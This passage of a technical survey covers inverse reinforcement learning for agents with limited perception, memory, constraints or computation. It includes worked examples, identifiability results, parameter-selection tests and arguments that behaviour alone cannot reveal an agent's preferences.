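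Ramponi and colleagues first tested the method on a grid with five kinds of region, worth −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. With accurate gradients, one update was enough to recover the weights, and with noisy ones several updates made up for the noise. The method also worked on learners that don't follow a policy gradient, including Q-learning. An earlier method by Jacq and colleagues, which assumes the learner improves at every step, failed on the policy-gradient learner and needed more updates for two of the others.

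They then tested their method on two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a reaching arm, observing updates 10 to 20 because earlier ones were too noisy. It found a useful reward for both, though the arm learned more slowly with it than with the true reward. The older method failed on the hopper. The comparison isn't quite even, because the older method had to learn a neural-network reward, while Ramponi and colleagues gave theirs a few well-chosen features, such as distance moved and effort.

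### Agents that cannot see the whole state

Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, consider experts whose observations don't reveal the state. They describe the expert's policy as a finite-state controller, which is a set of memory nodes. Each node has an action, and each possible observation sends the agent to a particular next node. In the corridor, the policy of alternating between right and left is a controller with two nodes. One use they have in mind is a spoken dialogue system with a policy that human experts wrote by hand without stating the reward function behind it.

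To show that a controller is optimal, an observer would have to compare it with infinitely many policies at infinitely many beliefs. Choi and Kim use a finite number of comparisons instead, at beliefs that the expert actually reaches, and propose three ways to choose the alternatives:

| Alternatives to the expert's controller | Two nodes, two actions, two observations | Five nodes, three actions, four observations |
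|---|---|---|
| Every one-step deviation from each node | 16 | 9,375 |
| Every new node that one step of dynamic programming can add | 8 | 1,875 |
| New nodes that differ from an old one after a single observation | 4 | at most 100 |

The last row assumes that the expert uses every action somewhere, since each unused action adds more alternatives. The comparisons are linear in the reward, so a linear program can find a reward that satisfies them. It favours rewards that have few non-zero entries and give the expert's policy a large total margin over the alternatives. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a reward can satisfy them all and still make some untested policy better than the expert's.

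This method allows for an agent's limited senses but not its limited memory. Choi and Kim require the controller to be optimal among all policies that use the agent's observations, including those with more nodes. Take the two-state example of Singh and colleagues, with $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and an agent that has one node and always plays A. Once it is in the second state, its return is −10. Playing B once and then A for ever would return −6.2, so the comparison rejects the true reward, even though the agent lacks the second node this plan needs. An observer who knows the size of the agent's memory should compare the agent only with controllers of that size, and so has to consider changing a node's action on every visit instead of just once.

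### Agents that must respect a constraint

Some agents could physically follow a policy but have to keep within a limit, such as an energy budget or a cap on risk. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this as an MDP with extra costs $\Psi$ whose expected discounted total must stay below a threshold. They show that, under mild conditions, a soft-optimal agent with such a constraint behaves exactly like an unconstrained one with the reward

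$$r - \xi\,\Psi,$$

where $\xi$ is a price per unit of the constrained cost, just high enough to keep the agent within the limit.

For example, a courier chooses between a fast route worth 5 and a slow one worth 3. Each fast trip carries one unit of risk, and the courier may average at most 0.2 units per trip. Without this limit, a courier who puts a weight of 1 on randomness would go fast 88% of the time. The limit lowers that to 20%, as if each unit of risk reduced the reward by 3.39. An observer who ignores the limit infers that the slow route is worth 1.39 more than the fast one.

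That reward predicts the courier's behaviour perfectly while the risk limit is in place. If the limit is removed, the courier will go fast 88% of the time, but the observer will still predict 20%.

An observer who knows about the limit avoids this mistake but learns less about the goal. The fast route could be worth up to 1.39 less than the slow one, or any amount more, and some penalty on the fast route would still explain the 20%. More generally, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that soft-optimal behaviour determines the reward up to potential-based shaping when there are no constraints, but may not when there are. They also prove that an inferred reward is guaranteed to carry over to new transitions and constraints only if the observer has identified the true reward up to a constant.

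### Several environments and several experts

To get that far, the observer needs to see the same goal pursued under different conditions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study soft-optimal experts with one shared reward and different transitions or discount factors. These experts can choose freely in every state. Each one's policy determines the reward except for one unknown value per state, and two experts must agree on the reward for every state-action pair:

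$$\lambda \log \pi_1(a \mid s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} P_1(s' \mid s,a)\,v_1(s') = \lambda \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} P_2(s' \mid s,a)\,v_2(s').$$

With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states there are $2|\mathcal{S}|$ unknown values. Adding a constant to the reward changes no policy, so one degree of freedom always remains. The observer can therefore identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix of this linear system has rank $2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$. This condition depends only on the environments, so the observer can check it before seeing any behaviour.

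Changing the discount factor alone can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant. With two actions, the condition is then that the difference between their transition matrices has rank $|\mathcal{S}| - 1$. The corridor meets this condition because, counting the goal as a fourth state, the difference between the matrices for "right" and "left" has rank 3. If two soft-optimal agents in the corridor see the states, share a reward and discount differently, their policies therefore determine that reward up to a constant.

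Other environments can never pass. If the state includes something the agent cannot influence, such as the weather, a bonus for sunny days adds the same amount to every policy's return, so observing more experts cannot reveal whether the bonus exists.

Rolland and colleagues checked the condition on 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all of them. The condition also held on a grid with 100 states, with either two levels of random movement or two discount factors. On a grid with wind, which the agent cannot influence, the reward could not be fully recovered. After four experts in different winds, further experts added no information. But an agent trained on the recovered reward still behaved optimally in a new wind, because the reward was right in the respects that mattered there.

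They found the same in a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states, the rank had to be 799 but was only 552. The recovered reward still predicted the firm's behaviour when productivity varied much more widely. When they told the observer that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), it could identify the weights exactly.

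Observing a less capable agent in the same environment can also help to infer the reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) assume that the observer sees one optimal expert and some weaker ones, and knows an upper limit on how much reward each weaker expert loses relative to the optimal one. The optimal expert's behaviour shows which actions are worse, but not by how much. If a weaker expert takes those actions and still loses little, they cannot be much worse. A weaker expert that behaves differently from the optimal one can therefore narrow the set of rewards that fit the observed behaviour, but Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating this smaller set takes more data.

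In the corridor, let $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ again be the penalties for a wrong action in each state. The behaviour of an agent that sees the states sets no upper limit on them. If the observer also watches the blind agent play $p = 0.586$ from state 1, and knows that it loses at most 9 compared with the agent that sees, then

$$2.41\,w_1 + 2.41\,w_2 + 0.71\,w_3 \le 9.$$

The true penalties of 1, 2 and 2 give 8.66, while a penalty of 4 in state 2 is already too large. This inference requires the observer to know how much the blind agent loses, but not that the agent is blind.

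## Inferring the policy class from behaviour, and where this fails

An observer can allow for an agent's limits only if it knows what they are. The gradient-based methods, for example, need a parametric form for the agent's policy, and Metelli and colleagues point out that the choice of form can affect the quality of the recovered reward. The observer can sometimes learn the limits from the agent's design. Otherwise it has to infer them from behaviour, often the same behaviour it is using to infer the goal.

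An agent's limits can be worth knowing for other reasons too. In *Configurable Environments in Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli (2022) gives the example of a teacher, who has to know what a student can do before choosing how to teach.

### Testing which parameters an agent controls

Metelli and colleagues propose a test that uses $n$ recorded state-action pairs from an agent that controls an unknown subset of $d$ policy parameters, with the rest at zero. The observer checks how well a policy with some of the parameters held at zero can explain the recorded actions. The observer does not need to know the agent's reward.

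Let $L(\theta)$ be the probability of the recorded actions, given the states, when the parameters are $\theta$. For a set $I$ of parameters, let $\Theta_I$ contain the settings in which every parameter outside $I$ is zero. The likelihood-ratio statistic compares the best fit within $\Theta_I$ with the best fit overall:

$$\lambda_I = -2\log\frac{\sup_{\theta \in \Theta_I} L(\theta)}{\sup_{\theta \in \Theta} L(\theta)}.$$

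If the parameters in $I$ are enough to explain the behaviour, the two fits are nearly equal and $\lambda_I$ is small. If the agent also uses a parameter outside $I$, $\lambda_I$ grows as the data accumulate. Wilks's theorem describes how large $\lambda_I$ can get by chance. When $I$ is sufficient and the data are plentiful, $\lambda_I$ has approximately a chi-squared distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as there are parameters held at zero.

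In the corridor, we can write the policy with three parameters:

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{right} \mid s)}{\pi(\text{left} \mid s)} = \theta_1 + \theta_2\,\mathbf{1}\{s=2\} + \theta_3\,\mathbf{1}\{s=3\}.$$

The first parameter sets a general tendency to go right, and the other two adjust it in states 2 and 3. An agent can use an adjustment only if it recognises the state, so the blind agent has $\theta_2 = \theta_3 = 0$ and $\theta_1 = \log\sqrt{2} \approx 0.347$.

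Suppose the observer records ten runs of an agent that sees the states. In every run, the agent goes right in state 1, left in state 2 and right in state 3. With all three parameters free, the model can give these actions a probability as close to 1 as we like. If we hold $\theta_2$ at zero, the probability of going right must be the same in states 1 and 2. The best fit for that probability is one half, and the statistic is $-2\log(1/2)^{20} \approx 27.7$.

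| Parameter held at zero | $\lambda$ after ten runs |
|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ | 13.9 |
| $\theta_2$ | 27.7 |
| $\theta_3$ | 0 |

Metelli and colleagues' simplified rule tests each parameter separately in this way, which takes $d$ tests, and keeps the parameters whose statistic exceeds a threshold. To keep the chance of any false positive below a chosen level $\delta$, the observer divides $\delta$ by the number of tests, a step known as the Bonferroni correction. The threshold is then the value that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds with probability $\delta/d$. For $\delta = 0.01$ and three parameters it is about 8.6, so the observer concludes that the agent uses $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. (Thirty actions are few for a large-sample approximation, but neither value is close to the threshold.)

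The simplified rule works only if the family is identifiable, meaning that no two parameter settings give the same policy. Suppose a car has two identical sensors, and its policy depends on the sum of their weights. If the observer holds either weight at zero, the other can compensate, so both statistics are zero and the rule discards both sensors. For linear policies, the observer can avoid this by removing features that are combinations of others. Neural networks are harder, because swapping two hidden neurons changes the parameters but not the policy.

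The combinatorial rule does not need this assumption. It tests every subset of the parameters, and accepts a subset $I$ if it is both sufficient and necessary:

$$\lambda_I \le c_{|I|} \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_{I \setminus \{i\}} > c_{|I|-1} \ \text{ for every } i \in I.$$

With the two identical sensors, this rule would accept two different subsets, each containing one of them. It also needs $2^d$ tests, which is more than a million for 20 parameters. Metelli and colleagues make a mistake in their recommended thresholds. For a subset of $l$ parameters, they use a chi-squared distribution with $l$ degrees of freedom, but Wilks's theorem gives $d - l$. The two agree only if the subset contains half of the parameters.

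An observer using the simplified rule can make two kinds of error. With probability $\alpha$ it includes a parameter that is really zero, and with probability $\beta$ it misses one that is not. For a broad group of linear policies, Metelli and colleagues prove bounds of the form

$$\alpha \le 2d\,e^{-k_1 c\,n}, \qquad \beta \le (2d-1)\sum_i e^{-k_2 (g_i - c)\,n},$$

where $c$ is the threshold and $g_i$ measures how much worse the fit is on average when $\theta_i$ is held at zero. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the number of parameters and on how much the features vary. Both bounds shrink exponentially with more data, and a higher threshold lowers the first but raises the second. The observer cannot calculate $k_1$ and $k_2$ in practice, which is why Metelli and colleagues recommend the chi-squared threshold. That keeps $\alpha$ below $\delta$ when $n$ is large. It gives no such control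 over $\beta$, which stays high if $g_i$ is small.

### A zero with two explanations

In the corridor, the statistic for $\theta_3$ was exactly zero, although the agent could see state 3. Moving right is the correct action in both states 1 and 3, so the agent had no reason to treat them differently. An agent that recognised state 2 but confused states 1 and 3 would have behaved identically. More runs would not help, because the statistic would stay at zero.

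This ambiguity between a limit and a preference is the main weakness of the test. Metelli and colleagues' theory covers only whether a parameter is zero, so the guarantee on $\beta$ does not apply to parameters that the agent controls but does not need.

Their solution is to change the environment so that the parameter matters. In their example of a grid where the goal is to reach the right edge, the agent's vertical position is irrelevant. If the observer moves the goal to the upper right corner, an agent that can perceive its vertical position will start to use it.

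In the corridor, the observer could reverse the actions in state 3, so that left leads to the goal and right leads back to state 2. An agent that sees every state now plays right, left, left and still takes three steps. An agent that confuses states 1 and 3 must use the same probability $q$ of going right in both. It should still always play left in state 2, and its average number of steps from state 1 is

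$$\frac{1}{q} + \frac{2}{1-q},$$

which is lowest at $q = \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.414$, where it equals 5.83. The two agents were indistinguishable before the change, but a few runs are now enough to tell them apart.

In larger problems the observer needs a way to choose the new environment. Ideally it would pick the one where holding the tested parameters at zero worsens the fit most, but that requires knowing how the agent will behave there. Metelli and colleagues instead suppose that the agent takes one gradient step from its current policy. The loss of fit is then at least proportional to

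$$\left\lVert \nabla_{\theta_I} J_\omega(\pi_\theta) \right\rVert^2,$$

where $\omega$ describes the environment and $I$ now contains the parameters under test. So the observer looks for an environment in which changing those parameters would quickly raise the agent's return. It estimates the gradient by reweighting runs from the old environment, with a penalty on environments that differ too much for the old runs to be informative.

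This calculation uses the agent's rewards, which Metelli and colleagues assume the observer has recorded along with the agent's states and actions. An observer that does not know the rewards can still try environments more or less at random. If a parameter becomes non-zero in one of them, that is good evidence that the agent controls it. If the parameter stays at zero, the observer cannot tell whether the agent is unable to change it or has not yet had a reason to.

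The agent must also adapt to the new environment. An agent that has stopped learning, or is stuck in a trap like "always left", will keep its old policy and appear to have less control than it does.

### Experiments on grids, cars and golf

Metelli and colleagues first tried the simplified rule on a five-by-five grid. The agent moves in four directions towards a target, and each action has a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. Its Boltzmann policy depends on its own row and column and the target's, but in each run it controls only a random subset of the policy's parameters. The observer can change where the agent and the target tend to start.

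Over 25 runs, the share of parameters that the observer wrongly included hardly depended on the amount of data, as the theory predicts. The share that it missed fell as it saw more episodes, and fell faster when it could change the starting positions. In one run, the agent could perceive everything except the target's column. It usually began in the bottom left corner with the target in the bottom right, so its own column mattered most, and the first test detected only that feature. After the observer spread the starting positions across the grid, it eventually identified all the features that the agent used. A version with continuous movement gave similar results.

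The driving simulator experiment tested what happens without identifiability. The driver's policy is a neural network with eight hidden neurons, and the observer must infer which inputs the network receives. The driver reads its speed and the two distance sensors on one side of the car, but not the two on the other side. With few episodes, the simplified rule was right more often than the combinatorial rule. With more data, the combinatorial rule approached the correct answer in all 100 runs, while the simplified rule was less reliable. With only five possible inputs, the combinatorial rule needs just 32 tests.

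Knowing which parameters the agent controls should also help an observer copy its policy, because there are fewer to estimate. Metelli and colleagues tested this on the grid by fitting the expert's policy with only the parameters that the simplified rule had selected, then comparing the result with a fit of all the parameters. They also tried ridge and lasso, two standard ways to prevent overfitting, which penalise the squares and the absolute values of the parameters respectively.

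The table gives two measures of error, each after 10 and 3,000 episodes. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the copied action probabilities are from the expert's. The second is the difference between the features that the two policies encounter over a run.

| Method | Divergence × 1,000 | Difference in features |
|---|---|---|
| Selected parameters, environment changed | 0.086, 0.011 | 12.3, 1.66 |
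| Selected parameters, environment fixed | 0.226, 0.033 | 16.4, 0.74 |
| All parameters, no penalty | 0.200, 0.036 | 3.0, 0.71 |
| All parameters, ridge | 0.157, 0.032 | 2.8, 0.78 |
| All parameters, lasso | 0.174, 0.030 | 2.9, 0.80 |
| True set of parameters | 0.141, 0.031 | 2.7, 0.76 |

Selecting parameters and changing the environment together gave the lowest divergence. The divergence was lower even than in the last row, where the observer was told exactly which parameters the expert controlled, so better knowledge of the policy class cannot be the whole reason. On the features that the policy encounters, selecting parameters did much worse than using all of them when data were scarce, and when the environment was changed, it was still worse after 3,000 episodes. The evidence that identifying the class improves imitation is therefore mixed.

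The minigolf experiment gives a stronger reason to learn an agent's limits. A player tries to putt a ball into a hole in as few strokes as possible, and hitting it past the hole ends the game with a large penalty. One player senses both the distance to the hole and the friction of the green, while another senses only the distance. A supervisor who wants to help can choose a putter length between 1 and 15. The best length is 5 for the player that senses friction and 11.5 for the one that does not.

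A supervisor that gives the second player a putter of length 5 is treating that player as if it could sense friction. Over 100 runs, this led to notably worse performance than using the simplified rule to identify what the player sensed and then choosing the length to suit. Using the rule did about as well as having a supervisor who knew the player's limits from the start. In this case the supervisor knew the goal and only had to find the limits.

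### Every reward fits some limit

When both the goal and the limits are unknown, either can explain the same behaviour. If we assume a smaller policy class, the feasible reward set can only grow or stay the same. In the extreme case, the class contains only the observed policy, which is then optimal under every reward function, so every reward function is feasible.

An observer who sees the blind agent go right with probability 0.586 in every state could explain it in several ways, even if rewards depend only on the state:

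| Assumed policy class | Rewards that fit |
|---|---|
| Only $p = 0.586$ | All, including +1 per step for staying in the corridor |
| Any $p$ from 0 to 1, the same in every state | −1 per step, among others |
| Every stationary Markov policy | 0 everywhere |

Any given action has the same probability under each of these explanations, so a likelihood-ratio test cannot choose between them. Metelli and colleagues rule out the first explanation by assuming that any parameter the agent cannot change is zero. Here $\theta_1$ is 0.347, so the observer concludes that the agent chose it. If someone had built the agent with $\theta_1$ fixed at 0.347, the observer would wrongly draw the same conclusion. The method can handle fixed values other than zero, but only if the observer knows them.

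Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state the problem in its most general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a planner as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of an agent's rationality, biases and limits. One example is the planner that picks the best policy in the class. The observer sees a policy $\pi$ and wants to find a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

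A theorem shows that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$. It is equivalent to a planner that chooses the best policy from a class containing only $\pi$.

An observer that knows the whole policy therefore can't learn anything about the reward unless it assumes something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann add that acting under such ignorance can lead to large losses. A result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 implies that, whatever policy the observer then adopts, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss. For a single choice between two actions with rewards from −1 to 1, the largest possible loss is 2. An observer that always picks the same action can lose the full 2, and one that tosses a fair coin can still lose 1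 on average.

The theorem alone isn't very worrying. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists still choose between them, usually by preferring simple ones. The paper's more important argument is that preferring simplicity does not work here.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes them. They then consider three ways to split any policy that nobody would accept as an account of what the agent wants:

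- The agent wants nothing, and its planner outputs the policy regardless.
- The agent wants to take exactly the actions it takes. Each one earns a reward of 1 and every other action earns 0, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent wants to avoid exactly the actions it takes, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three splits are nearly as simple as any split can be. In the simplest split that fits the policy, running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so a program for the policy need be only slightly longer than a program for that split. Building any of the three from the policy then takes only a few more instructions.

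A goal can compress behaviour, but a degenerate split can use the same compression. "Leave the maze as fast as possible" is much shorter than a list of the correct turn at each of a million junctions. A program can use that goal to calculate the fastest route, then attribute the route to an agent that wants nothing and follows it automatically. This description is longer than the sensible one only by the instruction to ignore the goal.

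The sign of the reward causes a similar problem. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ does with $-R$. Then $-p$ and $-R$ produce the same policy as $p$ and $R$, and are about as simple, since replacing "highest" with "lowest" does not make a program longer. In the corridor, an agent that sees the states and plays right, left, right may be choosing the best policy for a reward of −1 per step or the worst policy for a reward of +1 per step. An assistant that accepted the second explanation and planned competently would keep the agent in the corridor forever.

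These results depend on the programming language, since a contrived language could give the sensible pair the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann require a language in which operations such as negation are short. They also consider penalising slow programs, but this would not exclude a planner that ignores the reward, because it runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three splits above, but not combinations that use one of them in some states and another in the rest.

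They also conjecture that a reasonable account of a person is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify how far each decision falls short of the person's goals, and the policy alone does not contain that information. In one experiment they cite, digits from people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this bias for each person and product. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, across cultures and even within one person over time. The case for this conjecture is an argument, not a proof, because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable". The problem with the sign does not depend on this conjecture.

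### Why more data does not remove the need for a model of errors

Paul Christiano, writing on the Alignment Forum, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what would be left to solve if data and computation were unlimited. He imagines an observer who has a table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations, and who must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open.

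Machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but Christiano argues that even a perfectly accurate model of a person would only let an observer imitate that person. To do better than the person, the observer needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. That information comes from the model of errors, and the observer cannot use predictive accuracy to determine which model of errors is right.

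An observer that perfectly predicts the blind agent can reproduce its 11.66 steps. To find the three-step route, it must treat the agent's frequent right turns in state 2 as the result of a limit rather than a sign that the agent likes state 1. Both interpretations predict those turns equally well.

Christiano accepts that simple models of errors work in narrow domains such as driving, where people are roughly rational. He doubts that such models would work for designing a city or running a company, because human decisions come from many interacting processes and may have no clear ideal version. He expects a good model of human imperfections to be no easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Future research could overturn this judgement about difficulty, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would still hold.

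### What additional evidence can do

The observer often knows something about how the agent works. If a robot has no rear camera, the observer can ignore planners that respond to what is behind it. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues assume that an agent with limited rationality alternates between searching for a plan and acting on it. This lets their system infer goals from actions that are not optimal. People do something similar when they see somebody fail and still understand what the person was trying to do.

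A known flaw can even make a goal easier to infer, as a known blindness did in the corridor. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) gives an example with a dangerous hole and two rewards of different sizes. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, while an optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Only the optimistic agent's choice reveals which reward it values more.

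An agent's design determines which policies it could express, but the policy it ends up with also depends on how it learned, so knowing the design is not enough to know the planner. In the two-state problem, an observer who knew the trapped agent's policy class, but assumed the agent had found the best policy in that class, still excluded the true reward.

Varied environments can rule out many explanations of an agent's behaviour. If the blind agent starts in state 2 instead of state 1, its best $p$ changes from 0.586 to 0.551, whereas an agent with a fixed $p$ would not change. Yet the theorem still applies, because we can treat all the environments together as one large environment. A planner that ignores the reward can output 0.586 for one start and 0.551 for the other. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that their problem therefore differs from the usual ambiguity of rewards, much of which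 an observer can resolve by watching an optimal agent in enough environments.

In practice, new environments are most useful when the observer already knows something the agent wants. Suppose a robot sorts fruit by size and ignores colour. It may be unable to see colour, or its task may not require colour. The observer could put chargers only in red boxes. If the robot has been seeking chargers and now goes straight to the red boxes, it can see colour. If it keeps opening boxes at random, and has had time to learn where the chargers are, it probably cannot see colour. This test works only because the observer assumed that the robot wants to recharge.

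Observers can also assume that an agent plans in the same way across tasks. Suppose the agent behaves differently in several tasks in the same corridor. This rules out a single planner that ignores the reward, since it would always output the same policy. The behaviour still fits a greedy planner if the agent wants exactly the actions it takes in each task, and it also fits the negative of that planner with the reward negated. Now suppose the observer knows that the reward in one task is −1 per step, and the agent goes straight to the exit. This rules out both explanations, because a greedy planner would have no preference between actions that all give a reward of −1, and a planner that sought the worst outcome would never leave. A planner that is sensible in this task and perverse in the others would still fit the behaviour, but the assumption that the agent plans in the same way across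 tasks excludes it.

Learning a planner from data has had limited success so far. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a model to imitate the demonstrator's planning instead of assuming a particular bias. This could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the model needed an approximate planner that gradient methods could adjust, and the loss from giving up an exact planner was much larger than this gain. They conclude that, for the foreseeable future, observers need to combine flexible learning with existing knowledge of human biases.

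People can infer each other's preferences, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is not a counterexample, because people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as rational, and these assumptions do not come from observing behaviour alone. An artificial observer could use the same assumptions if somebody could write them down.

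Finally, an observer may be able to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a full house against Bob. Only one pair of cards would give Bob a better hand, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, perhaps because she wants the money and is relying on the odds. She may instead want Bob to win, because she hopes to flatter him, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Either motive would explain the call, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

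An observer who can read Alice's decision procedure could settle the matter, because the procedure reveals something that her call does not. In one version, Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

This evidence depends on knowing what the parts of the procedure represent. A variable called "probability of winning" may not track the probability of winning, and brains and trained neural networks don't come with named variables. The observer would have to work out what each internal quantity represents, a difficulty that also arises in tests on language models. The observer could change a quantity and see how the agent's decisions respond, but would again need an assumption about how the agent turns desires into actions in order to call one quantity a belief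 and another a desire.

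## Agents limited by the cost of information and computation

Many agents could find a better policy by spending more time or attention. A chess player could analyse a move for another hour, and a commuter could study the forecast before leaving home. To infer such an agent's goal from its behaviour, an observer needs a model of what the agent gives up when it thinks or gathers information.

### The best program for a given machine

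Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, treat limited computation as a restriction on the policy class. Their agent is a program running on a machine $M$ that can execute only so many instructions per time step, so the program may still be computing when the next observation arrives. A policy is feasible on $M$ if some program in the machine's language $\mathcal{L}_M$ produces each action when the policy requires it. A "bounded-optimal" agent runs the program with the highest expected utility $V$ across the environments $\mathbf{E}$ that it may face:

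$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

The resulting policy is the best-in-class policy for the class of feasible policies, which may depend on everything the agent has observed so far.

A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would find the right move, but Russell and Subramanian remark that it may take $10^{50}$ times too long, so it would lose on time under tournament rules. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Because that number is finite, at least one of the programs has the best expected score under tournament rules. A bounded-optimal program therefore exists, although nobody knows which one it is.

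Earlier definitions of limited rationality required the agent to choose the best deliberation for each decision, taking into account the time and computation it uses. Russell and Subramanian object that this choice also takes computation, and is often harder than the original decision. Their alternative, bounded optimality, requires the agent to run the best program its hardware allows, which a designer can choose in advance. An observer who assumes bounded optimality therefore assumes that the agent's design or training found that program.

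### A fixed limit or a price

A limit on computation can be a deadline or a penalty for each extra second. Russell and Subramanian prove that with a known deadline, the best program runs the single best decision rule that finishes in time. If there is instead a constant penalty of $c$ per second, the best program runs the rule for which quality minus $c$ times running time is highest.

They use an example with three rules. The first has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, the second has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and the third has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. Suppose the agent must run one of them.

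| Limit on the agent | Best rule | Best rule if all rewards double |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline after 6 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Cost of 0.05 per second | 7 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Cost of 0.15 per second | 2 seconds | 7 seconds |

Doubling every reward never changes the best policy in a fixed class, but an agent penalised for time spent thinking will think longer when more is at stake. An observer who can change the stakes can therefore test which kind of limit the agent has. Use of the 5-second rule would also suggest a deadline. Each second of computing adds 0.1 to quality, so the slowest rule is best when the penalty per second is below 0.1, and the fastest is best when it is above 0.1. No penalty makes the 5-second rule the only best choice, although a deadline can.

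### Paying for information

It may also take effort for an agent to adapt its actions to the state, because it has to look, remember or concentrate. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how much actions depend on the state by the mutual information between the two. The measure is zero if the agent behaves the same way in every state, and grows as the agent's choices reveal more about the state.

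Take a single decision, with the state drawn from $\mu$. Let $\rho(a) = \sum_s \mu(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$ be the overall frequency of action $a$. With a price of $\lambda$ per unit of information, the agent maximises

$$\sum_s \mu(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \left[ r(s,a) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\rho(a)} \right].$$

The states interact only through $\rho$, the policy's overall action frequencies, so replacing $\rho$ with any fixed distribution $q$ over actions separates them. This raises the information penalty by $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\rho$ from $q$, which is never negative and is zero when $q = \rho$. The agent can therefore choose $q$ along with its policy, and the best $q$ will equal $\rho$.

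With $q$ fixed, the agent can maximise the sum over actions in each state separately, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative $r(s,a) - \lambda \log(\pi(a \mid s)/q(a)) - \lambda$ is the same for every action the agent uses. Solving for the policy and setting $q = \rho$ gives

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(a)\, e^{r(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \rho(b)\, e^{r(s,b)/\lambda}}.$$

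This is a Boltzmann policy with each action weighted by its overall frequency. If the agent uses all actions equally often, the weights cancel, leaving the ordinary Boltzmann policy. In a task with many steps, $r(s,a)$ becomes the action's long-run value minus future information penalties, and $\rho$ weights each state by how often the agent visits it.

The weight $\lambda$ on information acts as a temperature. As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the agent becomes an ordinary optimiser. When $\lambda$ is so high that no information is worth using, the agent must act the same way in every state, like the blind agent in the corridor.

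### Mistaking a habit for a preference

Suppose a commuter chooses between a bus and a bicycle each morning, with $\lambda = 1$. The weather makes the bus better by 2.4 on three days in four and the bicycle better by 2.4 on the fourth. Under the best policy, the commuter takes the bus 80% of the time. With this overall rate and $e^{2.4} \approx 11$, the probability of taking the bus is $8.8/(8.8 + 0.2) \approx 0.978$ on days that favour the bus and $0.8/(0.8 + 2.2) \approx 0.267$ on days that favour the bicycle. Weighted by how often each kind of day occurs, these probabilities average to 0.8, which matches the overall rate.

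On a morning when the two options are equally good, the formula reduces to $\pi(a \mid s) = \rho(a)$, so the commuter still takes the bus 80% of the time. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann policy at temperature 1 infers from these 4-to-1 odds a preference of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ for the bus, and makes the same error in every kind of weather.

| Weather | True advantage of the bus | Probability of taking the bus | Inferred advantage |
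|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the bus | 2.40 | 97.8% | 3.78 |
| Favours neither | 0 | 80% | 1.39 |
| Favours the bicycle | −2.40 | 26.7% | −1.01 |

The inferred values predict the commuter's choices perfectly until the weather pattern changes. If the commuter moves to a city where the bicycle is the better choice on three days in four, and has time to form new habits, the share of bus trips will fall to 20%, but the observer will predict 44%.

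An observer who knows that information is costly can correct the error by estimating $\rho$ from the same recordings:

$$r(s,a) - r(s,b) = \lambda \left[ \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} - \log \frac{\rho(a)}{\rho(b)} \right].$$

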